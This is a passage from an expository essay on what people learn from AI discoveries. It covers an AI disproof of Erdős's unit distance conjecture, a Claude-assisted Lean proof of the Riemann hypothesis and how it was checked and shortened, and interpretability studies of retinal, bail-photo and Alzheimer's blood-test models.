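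Erdős used this trick to get at least *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a fixed positive number. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The best known upper limit, from 1984, is about *n*^(4/3), which would allow many more pairs. But nobody improved on the grid for 80 years, and most experts came to believe Erdős. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and later $500.

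In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong. It showed that, for some fixed number ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. This contradicts his conjecture because a fixed gain in the exponent, however small, eventually exceeds one that shrinks towards zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt. People then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

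### How number fields produce the points

Each point in the plane corresponds to a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The points of a grid are the numbers for which *a* and *b* are whole, and these numbers have factors, as ordinary whole numbers do. The prime 5, for example, equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length 1. Other primes, such as 13 and 17, factor in the same way, and each one that Erdős used doubled the number of possible directions for a step of the chosen length.

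A number field is a system of numbers made by extending the ordinary fractions with a solution of some polynomial equation. Its degree measures how much larger it is than the fractions. The field behind Erdős's grid has degree 2. In the kind of field used here, with degree 2*f*, each number has *f* complex coordinates. The field's whole numbers form a lattice, which is a regular grid in a space of many dimensions.

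In outline, the proof turns that lattice into points in the plane as follows:

1. Choose a field in which a fixed prime, such as 101, splits into *f* pairs of factors. (Strictly these are prime ideals, which do the job of factors where ordinary factorisation fails.)
2. Form fractions by deciding, for each pair, which factor goes on top and which underneath. This gives at least 2^*f* choices. Some do not correspond to actual numbers, but sorting the choices into classes and comparing those in the largest class leaves plenty that do. Every coordinate of these numbers has length 1.
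3. Take all the lattice points inside a window of fixed width, after dividing the lattice by a fixed number so that it contains the fractions. Adding one of the fractions to a point far enough from the edge gives another point in the window.
4. Keep only one coordinate of each point, which is a point in the plane. Any two points that differed by one of the fractions are now exactly one unit apart.

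The window contains at most *A*^*f* points, and the construction gives at least *B*^*f* pairs, ignoring a factor of 2. If *B* is larger than *A*, the exponent is at least log *B* / log *A*, which is greater than 1 and does not depend on *f*. For example, if *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, the exponent would be about 1.02 for every field. There would be 2.6 times as many pairs as points with *f* = 10, and nearly 14,000 times as many with *f* = 100.

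It is difficult to keep *A* and *B* fixed while *f* grows, because in most families of fields the lattice becomes sparser and the number of classes rises so fast that the gain disappears. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields, each inside the next, that avoid this problem. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, describes the change from Erdős's method as a reversal. Erdős kept one field and used more and more primes, whereas the new proof keeps the same primes and changes the field.

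### Nine mathematicians rewrite the proof

Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt, who knew the theory of such towers, to check the proof, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. He and eight others then wrote a version about four pages long. Alon and colleagues split the proof into two lemmas, one about lattices and one about number fields. They made the second lemma more general than the proof required so that others could modify it.

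They also found that the model had made the proof more complicated than necessary. It used several primes and had to balance their number against the difficulty of making them all split. Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough if one used high powers of its factors, because a power *k* gives *k* + 1 choices for each pair instead of two. The model built its towers in steps of degree 3, apparently to avoid some "nuisances" with degree 2, but the nine found degree 2 simpler to write down. A 2021 paper by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already produced towers in which infinitely many primes split, so the model's balancing was unnecessary.

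The rewritten proof gives an explicit gain in the exponent of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The gain is so small partly because the mathematicians wanted a short proof and chose the smallest power that works, which makes *B* barely larger than *A*. Using a power 2.7 times as high in their formula gives a gain of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Sawin then raised the gain to about 0.014 by improving the method. The true exponent is therefore between about 1.014 and 1.333.

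To improve a construction that much, a person has to know which parts of it limit the result. Sawin also tried the idea on two related problems and explained the difficulties. The first is to find the smallest number of different distances that *n* points can have. For this problem, a prime factor of size 101 would improve the count by a factor of only 1 + 1/101, or about 1%, while the losses from using a field of high degree would be roughly as large as before. The second problem, unit distances in three-dimensional space, has a similar obstacle and others as well.

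This is good evidence that Sawin learned a principle from the machine's proof, because he could apply the reason behind it to new cases, including cases where it fails. The group thanks ChatGPT for finding a reference for one standard bound, but a librarian could have given them the same help.

### Whether the idea was new

Nearly every idea in the proof was already known. Number theorists had counted numbers of length 1 in a fixed field. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar sorting argument for another purpose, and coding theorists had built lattices from infinite towers of fields. Alon and colleagues single out as new the step of letting the field's degree grow without limit to place points in a plane.

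Sawin explains why an expert who tried this approach might have given up on it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer field and take more and more of its points. For any such field, the calculation gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that a larger field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree and failed. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

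Few people were looking for a counterexample. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it never occurred to him to disprove the conjecture. The model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to disprove it, and went through ideas from many areas before settling on this one. Thomas Bloom thinks it was unlikely that one person would work on the problem, doubt Erdős, believe that other number fields were worth the time, and know enough about towers of fields to finish the job, all of which a person would have needed to find the counterexample.

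The nine differ on how much credit the idea deserves. Shankar calls the proof original and ingenious, but also very "human". Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together a month earlier and they had spent a similar amount of time on it. Nobody can test that, and she adds that without the model's proof there was no particular reason to assemble them. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

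Gowers suggests a way to make the question more precise. Imagine the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct a proof. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*

The first term is 2^*k* because someone without the hints could try every possible list of that length. Ten bits of hints replace about a thousand attempts, and 20 bits about a million. For the unit distance disproof, Gowers's first two hints would be to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. Sawin supplied a third, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about distinct distances. He stresses that he is speculating.

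A short list of hints also makes a proof easy to learn, because the expert has little new to take in. The disproof was easy to understand because it was close to known mathematics, which also makes it look less original. In the terms used for chess programs, the model reasoned in a new way about things people already knew.

Bloom asks whether the proof has taught people anything about discrete geometry, the field the problem comes from, and gives a "moderated yes". Mathematicians now know that deep number theory has more to contribute there than they suspected. But they did not gain the new geometric tools that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would probably have required.

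### The Riemann hypothesis

The second proof concerns the prime numbers. For a number *s* greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

The function can also be written as a product with one term for each prime, so its behaviour determines how the primes are spread out. Mathematicians extend it to complex values of *s* and study its zeros, the values at which it equals 0. Some zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the others have real part ½.

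This limits how irregular the primes can be. A smooth formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error is never much larger than √*x*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula misses the exact count by about 38,000. People could check such cases one at a time, but the proof covers all numbers.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and announced it on 20 November 2026. The proof also establishes the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions, which describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the dates from his four-page note. He began in earnest on 6 October, made the main breakthrough on 15 November and reached the generalised version the next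 day.

Alpöge chose the approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. To prove a limit on how many solutions certain equations can have, Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions. Checking for repeated zeros requires calculus, which does not work on whole numbers.

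Alpöge's substitute was a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude worked out how long to make the chain. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), it proposed the square root of *X*, a quantity in the argument, and Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

He also admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His account of them came from a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense". When he announced the proof, he could explain his initial strategy but not all of the argument that completed it. Nobody could fully explain this proof at first, whereas nine people could soon explain the unit distance disproof.

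### What a formal check guarantees

Alpöge published 17,374,215 lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments, but no ordinary written proof. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps.

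A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to get through the code, without stopping to think. Only one of its 175,000 or so files contained any comments. A computer can check the proof because each step has to follow only from earlier steps. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this without having to interpret the overall argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. One independent checker took 28 minutes to approve the proof, and another took just over three.

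The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. Its volunteers had confirmed four things:

- The statement in the code really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- The proof itself is valid.

The first check relied on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in that library more than a year earlier, so nobody had written the statement to suit this proof. For the last check, the volunteers used several kernels. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument, assuming the standard axioms of set theory. This matters because Lean's kernel had a flaw earlier in the year, according to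 Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Rubinstein (2026) checked the code at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code does not assume the hypothesis in order to prove it. An independent kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on and found no errors.

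Valid code can still prove something other than a paper's main theorem. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, about 290 of them with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes Xena's finding that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have been misled.

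The Riemann proof passed all the checks, so mathematicians can rely on the theorem as firmly as on any other. They had already proved many results by assuming the generalised hypothesis, and those results no longer depend on an assumption.

The checks don't reveal which of the millions of steps contain the important ideas. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading user of Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A chess endgame table has the same limitation. Hector Pasten, a mathematician at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, had hoped for more from a proof. In IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, he compares a proof that is both correct and understood to a Rosetta Stone, because it would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics.

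### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The length of the code is a poor guide to the length of the argument. Formal proofs are usually longer than written ones, and the ratio between their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody could calculate it for the Riemann proof because there was no finished written version. Alpöge said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later said he had been joking, and that he acknowledged that the code contained much that was unnecessary.

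Volunteers tried to shorten the proof. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how they mapped the code and found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it. The rest consisted of tools for that argument, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. But when the volunteers deleted everything the main theorems did not use, the code shrank by at most about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled.

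On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions, which they had made with Claude. One has about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 as many as the original. The other has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read. Sernau expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that had been hard to see across separate files, and condensed the result again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The next day Rubinstein confirmed that the 76,000-line version proves the same five theorems.

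A patient team could read 76,000 lines, which would take one person about 160 working days at a line a minute. The proof is therefore no longer too long to read, though it may still be too hard to follow. No mathematician had read it through when Sernau released it. The version meant for human readers is four times as long as the compact one.

The nine mathematicians simplified the unit distance disproof themselves, which required them to understand it. In this rewriting, by contrast, Claude wrote all of the new Lean code and its documentation, while people suggested directions. Sernau and his colleagues may have learned a good deal from the work, but the shorter file is not evidence that they did.

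### Looking for the main ideas

Some mathematicians are trying to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein has come closest to an account in the style of classical number theory. His first draft, posted the day after the announcement, was 164 pages long, and his second, posted a day later, was 265. He wrote both with help from Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he explains the basic argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes to elliptic curves, a kind of equation long studied in number theory. One of the central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. These two properties conflict. For example, any nonzero whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ must be at least 1,024 in size, so if one can prove that a multiple of 2¹⁰ is smaller than that, it must be zero. This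 looks like Stepanov's argument carried over to whole numbers, with divisibility in place of repeated zeros and size in place of degree.

People now have a rough idea of why the proof works, which they didn't have on the first day, but they can't yet carry out the argument. Rubinstein's draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it proves in full. The Lean code guarantees that the theorem is true, so the gaps are only in the explanation. Rubinstein has also worked through the simplest case completely, using a curve called the lemniscate. That may help a learner more than the general outline, because learners can test their understanding of an example by calculating.

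Others have produced much longer accounts. A project called rh-lean-roadmap published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared a version with 1,155. Both accounts let a reader follow the argument step by step and trace it back to the code. But AI systems did much of the writing, and no independent mathematician had fully reviewed either account by the start of December. Lean checks only the code, so it will not catch any mistakes in the explanations.

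On 29 November the AI company Axiom Math extended the method to the zeta functions of two large families of number fields, one of which supplied the points in the unit distance disproof. The extension relies on three theorems that its code takes from other work without proving them, and Root.cz notes that someone still has to confirm that the code states them correctly. The extension alone does not show whether mathematicians have learned a principle, because an AI system can adapt code that no person fully understands. Adapting the method by hand would have been strong evidence that they had.

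People may learn less from this proof than they expected, given its importance. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador maps the areas of mathematics that the proof draws on and says that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. In March, Tao had thought that a problem like this would probably need one, or at least a new connection between areas nobody had linked. Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. Zador is not a mathematician and made the map by automatic analysis of text and code, so it can show which fields the proof uses but not how original the steps are. Even a long search can produce a short idea, and if Rubinstein's 15 steps hold up, people will be able to learn that idea however Claude found it.

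### Length, familiarity and what people could do next

By early December 2026 the two proofs compared as follows:

| | Unit distance disproof | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest complete version | About four pages | About 76,000 lines of Lean |
| Known ideas it starts from | Erdős's grid and towers of number fields | Stepanov's method and theta lifts |
| Who simplified it | Nine mathematicians | Claude, with directions from people |
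| What people could do next | Raise the exponent and say where the method fails | Use the theorem, outline the argument and work one simple case |

Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the checking went smoothly because the argument fits into a few pages that a graduate student in number theory could follow. He suggests that if the digested version had been a little longer, some of the group might have been less willing to spend time on the details. A group like this could not have begun to check 17 million lines without a computer.

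Both proofs began from methods that specialists knew, so familiarity alone cannot explain why people understood one much faster. The unit distance disproof used a few known results, and Litt could check it quickly because he already knew the hardest of them. The Riemann proof combines several advanced theories that few people know well in full, and its co-discoverer had not mastered some of them.

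The comparison is also unfair because the Riemann proof had been public for only about two weeks. Its readers started with an uncommented archive and already have an outline with a worked example. Mathematicians often need years to understand a major human proof, and they may yet find a version of this one that a specialist can learn in a term.

A third AI proof suggests that a proof's originality can matter separately from its length. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version in Lean. The conjecture concerns how well a fast program can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. For example, suppose the task is to divide the people in a network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The proof implies that guaranteeing noticeably more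 is NP-hard, which means no fast method can do it unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is a stronger claim to novelty than most of the nine mathematicians made for the unit distance disproof. Experts have fewer old results to trace a new construction back to, so in Gowers's terms they might need a longer list of hints. They could also gain more from digesting it, since they would have a tool that no one had before rather than a new use for existing tools.

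## Patterns that models found in medical and social data

A formal check can establish that a machine's proof is correct before anyone understands it, but no comparable check exists for a pattern in data. A model may predict well because it has picked up a real fact about eyes, courts or blood, or because of an accident in how people collected the examples. To learn from such a model, people have to find out what pattern it relies on and whether that pattern is real.

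### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

Eye doctors look for signs of disease in fundus photographs, which show the retina and other structures at the back of the eye. They could not tell from these photographs whether a patient was a man or a woman. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could do so with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that, given photographs from a random man and a random woman, the network would pick out the man's 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

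Poplin's team made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of their samples and the blood vessels in 71%. They don't show which features of those parts matter, so a doctor who learns that the vessels matter still does not know whether men's are longer, thicker or straighter than women's.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used pictures of this kind only to generate hypotheses, which they then tested by measurement. The University of British Columbia team trained its own network on 3,306 photographs, leaving out diseased eyes so that the network could not rely on diseases more common in one sex. The network reached an AUC of 0.73 on new photographs from Vancouver and 0.66 on photographs from a public collection. A second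 network, trained on the same photographs with the labels shuffled, did no better than chance.

They then altered photographs to make the network more confident that an eye was male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures that resembled vessels, and a sharper optic disc. The researchers formed 14 hypotheses from these pictures and the saliency maps, such as that men's vessels have more branches. Nine held up when they measured 100 photographs the network had never seen, and five of those nine held up again on another 400. Men had a darker area around the optic disc and more vessel coverage in the upper part of the retina nearest the temple. Their vessels also had more branch points, more branches and greater total length, which are three ways of measuring nearly the same thing.

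Men averaged 50 more branches than women in the first set of photographs but only 16 more in the second, and a seemingly large difference in the size of the optic disc disappeared. The five results that held up are not equally secure. Two of them only just passed the statistical tests, which treated photographs of both eyes as independent, although some people seem to have contributed both.

### Fifteen minutes of training

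Delavari and colleagues next tried to teach people what they had found. They asked 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs to look at 100 pairs, each showing a man's eye and a woman's, and pick the man's. The participants then saw a short presentation on the new features and practised on 50 pairs with feedback, which took about 15 minutes altogether. Finally, they judged another 100 pairs without feedback.

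| | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Without the network's help, both groups could now do something that no eye doctor had been able to do. The doctors' years of experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sexing day-old chicks. People thought that skill took long experience until researchers pointed out one simple feature, and novices then matched the professionals. Similarly, the students who used Metagol's rule could apply an idea that they had failed to find on their own.

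It is less clear how much of the gain came from the network's features. Everyone received both the presentation and the practice pairs, so there was no comparison group that learned from labelled examples alone. The measurements also give some reason for doubt. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone who counted branch points exactly in the set of 400 photographs would pick the man's eye only about 58% of the time. Using all five features would give about 65% if each added new information, but three of them overlap and add little. Yet people reached 66% by eye. Perhaps the test photographs showed the differences more clearly, or people learned something from the practice pairs that nobody has named.

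Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything their small network had learned, since the two scored similarly. But Poplin's network, which trained on about 540 times as many photographs, did far better than both. Ipek Oruc, who supervised the study, accepts in Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that more differences remain to be found. Some may lie in the macula, the centre of the retina, which the team had not singled out. In a later study of patients with diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), saliency maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features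 behind the best predictions as elusive.

A machine can also help just by showing that a pattern exists. After networks had learned to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, a Japanese group measured about 40 features that clinicians already knew, such as the angles of the vessels and the colour around the optic disc, and combined them into a formula with an AUC of about 0.78 for young adults (*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, 2023). That is higher than the Vancouver network's AUC, and the group reached it without looking inside any network. Delavari and colleagues object that the group tested all its measurements on one set of photographs without correcting for how many there were, so some of the differences it found between the sexes may be false positives.

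People can try to identify men's eyes by looking for denser blood vessels and a darker ring around the optic disc, but nobody has yet explained why men's eyes should have these features.

### What judges respond to in a photograph

Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law this should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained models to predict these decisions from 51,751 cases in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, setting some aside for testing. With the charge, the criminal record, the defendant's age and sex, and the police photograph, they reached an AUC of 0.780. With the photograph alone they reached 0.625. Measured from the 0.5 that guessing would give, the face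 therefore supplies a large part of the signal:

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%

By one measure, a defendant's face accounts for about a quarter of the predictable variation in judges' decisions about whom to jail. Judges are hard to predict, so that is only about 3% of all the variation. But the quarter of defendants whose faces the model rated most likely to lead to jail were jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it rated least likely. The model predicts what judges do and can't be used to judge a defendant's character.

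The model might only have rediscovered known prejudices. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the photographs for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists already knew mattered (attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness). To capture what people know but cannot put into words, they also showed people pairs of defendants matched on sex, race and age, and paid them for each correct guess about which one the judge had jailed. Even with feedback, people were right only 51.4% of the time.

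All of this, along with age, sex and race, explained 22% of the variation in the model's predictions. Controlling for these factors only reduced the regression coefficient between the model's predictions and the judges' decisions from 0.70 to 0.62. Most of what the model had found was therefore new to the people who guessed. They were online workers, who may know little about courts, but staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society did not recognise the pattern either.

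To find out what the pattern was, the researchers generated pairs of faces that differed as little as possible except in the predicted chance of jail. Comparing real photographs does not work well, because any two faces differ in many irrelevant ways. Saliency maps did not help either. When the researchers tried one on a model that estimates age, it highlighted almost the whole face.

For this they trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces synthetic faces and another tries to tell them from real ones, so that each improves against the other. The procedure then ran as follows:

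1. Take a synthetic face and change it in the direction that most raises or lowers the predicted chance of jail. Allow only changes that the face-generating network can produce, because otherwise the result soon stops looking like a face.
2. Show people pairs of altered faces, ask which one the model rates as more likely to be jailed, and tell them the answer.
3. Ask them to describe the difference in words.
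4. Have other people rate real photographs for the feature they named, and compare the ratings with the model's predictions and the judges' decisions.
5. Make new pairs that do not differ in that feature, and repeat.

People's accuracy started barely above chance and soon reached nearly 70%. According to Bocconi University's *When well groomed face keeps you out jail*, more than 30% of them then named the same feature, how well groomed the person looked. In the second round, they named a heavy or wide face. Judges released people with either feature more often. Release rates differed between the top and bottom quarters by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 for heaviness, compared with 4.8 between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

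People who had money at stake and 50 chances to learn did not manage to use the link between untidiness and worse treatment, even though it seems obvious. Few would have guessed that a wide face helps. The 70% figure is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from faces altered to bring out the pattern and does not measure how well anyone would predict a real judge. The named features are more useful, since a defence lawyer who accepts the finding about untidiness can tell clients to tidy themselves up before the hearing.

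Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure cannot produce a wholly new concept, because people have to name what they see. It finds previously unknown facts that people can describe in existing words. Participants probably could not describe an idea like the one behind AlphaZero's odd bishop move, which even the researchers could not state as a principle.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

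For many medical predictions, researchers never identify the feature the model used. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a 2021 study in which a neural network predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays better than clinicians, but the researchers could not isolate the defects it had detected.

In January 2026 the AI company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported more success with a blood test. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, or small pieces of genetic data, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN. Some of the data came from cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. With another network on top, Pleiades could predict from these fragments whether a person had Alzheimer's disease.

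Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* explains how the two companies looked for the signal. They expected it to be methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. They split the model's activations into separate features, much as Schut and colleagues had looked for concept vectors in AlphaZero, and traced which ones affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the effect, and all nine varied with the length of the DNA fragments. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but no one had systematically studied it in Alzheimer's disease.

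One reason to take this seriously is that Pleiades represented biologically meaningful lengths differently from others. Its internal representation of length bent sharply near 167 base pairs. DNA in a cell winds around spools of protein, and a fragment of that length is the DNA from one spool plus the linking piece attached.

Nobody can judge fragment lengths by eye, so Goodfire and Prima Mente tested whether a simple formula could replace the model. They computed seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that most reliably separated patients from healthy people. On 25 people from a separate group, the formula using these 11 measures had an AUC of 0.78. Similar formulas scored 0.55 using methylation and 0.54 using the type of cell the DNA came from. A formula combining all three kinds of measure scored 0.84. It did not detect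 Parkinson's disease (0.51), so it was probably not just detecting general damage to the brain.

These numbers are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.78 runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the formula could be little better than chance or nearly perfect. That interval also overlaps with the one for methylation, 0.29 to 0.79. The main study had only 81 people, and with thousands of candidate measures and so few patients, some will separate the groups by luck. The companies guarded against this by keeping only measures that were selected in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data, but every resampling drew on the same people, so a chance pattern among them could recur each time. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, warn that a pattern from one small group of patients may not hold in a wider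 population.

On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Calling it "major" is premature, because the company said in January that tests on larger groups were under way, and no outside team appears to have published such a test. So far, researchers have gained a good reason to study fragment length, which they might otherwise have ignored for years.

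### Protein structures without a feel for folding

AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes are far more accurate and useful than any of these models' predictions, but they have taught people less about how to do the task themselves. Ludwig and Mullainathan call protein folding a "closed world" problem. Scientists know the underlying physical and chemical rules, but working out their consequences for a whole protein takes too much computation, so a model of folding mostly gives people results they could not have calculated. Nobody knows the rules that govern a judge's reaction to a face, so a model of judges can help people find one.

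Brinkmann and colleagues made a similar judgement of AlphaFold in 2025, but it may be out of date, since researchers have begun to examine the inner workings of biological models, as Goodfire did with Pleiades. The judgement would be overturned if biologists, without using AlphaFold, could predict how a new sequence or a mutation in a known one affects a protein's shape better than they could before the program existed. Until then, most of them are getting answers from AlphaFold rather than learning to make the predictions themselves.

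### Artefacts and invented explanations

A model's accuracy can come from how people collected the data. Suppose two clinics serve different ethnic groups and their cameras tint photographs slightly differently. *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (2024) points out that a network will infer a patient's ethnicity more easily from the tint than from the anatomy of the eye. This pattern is an artefact and will fail as soon as a clinic buys a new camera.

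Background colour does affect real models. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) standardised it in a set of retinal photographs without changing the vessels or optic disc. The accuracy of RETFound, a large retinal model, fell from 80.6% to 72.5%. Some of the lost information may not have been an artefact, because colour can also reflect disease.

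People make the problem worse because they can explain almost any pattern after the fact. For a long time surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, reasoning that this would leave less cancer to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show the theory was false (*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, 2025).

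Ludwig and Mullainathan show why a few examples will nearly always fit some explanation. Suppose a defendant's face has 1,000 features, each equally likely to be present or absent, and only one affects whether the judge jails the defendant. Two random faces will differ in about 500 features, so a person who compares one jailed defendant with one released defendant has about 500 possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong. Even after ten such pairs, about one irrelevant feature will have differed in all ten.

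The researchers compare interpreting the altered faces to taking a Rorschach test, in which people project their own ideas onto inkblots, so they had strangers interpret the faces instead. If many strangers independently name the same feature, it is unlikely to be one researcher's projection. The strangers might still share a prejudice, so other people then rated real photographs for the feature.

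Researchers can also fool themselves by trying many analyses and keeping the ones that work. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 of their cases and did not use them until a journal had accepted the paper. They then repeated the main analyses on those cases and got similar results. This protects against chance findings but less so against artefacts, because cases set aside from the same county share the same cameras and habits as the rest.

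Data from a different source are a harder test for a model. One network that predicts sex from retinal photographs was 86.5% accurate on photographs from its original source and 78.6% accurate on those from elsewhere, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. Most of what it had learned carried over, but the rest may have been specific to the original collection or the people in it.

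Even a pattern that holds everywhere may not be causal. Well-groomed defendants might differ from others in some way that judges notice in court but that doesn't show in a photograph. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore ran an experiment in which participants played the judge, using a criminal record and a photograph for each defendant. The researchers randomly altered the photographs to make defendants look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. Participants chose to jail the less groomed and thinner-faced versions more often. Because the alterations were random, the defendants' appearance must have caused the difference, at least in these simulated cases.

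Researchers can't run that experiment on the Alzheimer's finding, because they can't give people longer or shorter DNA fragments. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. For example, a difference in how long clinics store blood before processing it might change the fragments. Studying larger groups of patients would help rule that out, but explaining why the disease would alter the fragments will take laboratory work.

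## Whether language models can teach people what they can do

Researchers had to work out what the retina, courtroom and blood-test models had learned, because those models could only make predictions. People can ask a language model how it solved a problem, and ask again if the answer makes no sense. But many people who are good at something teach it badly, and the same could be true of language models.

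### Planning with a model, then working alone

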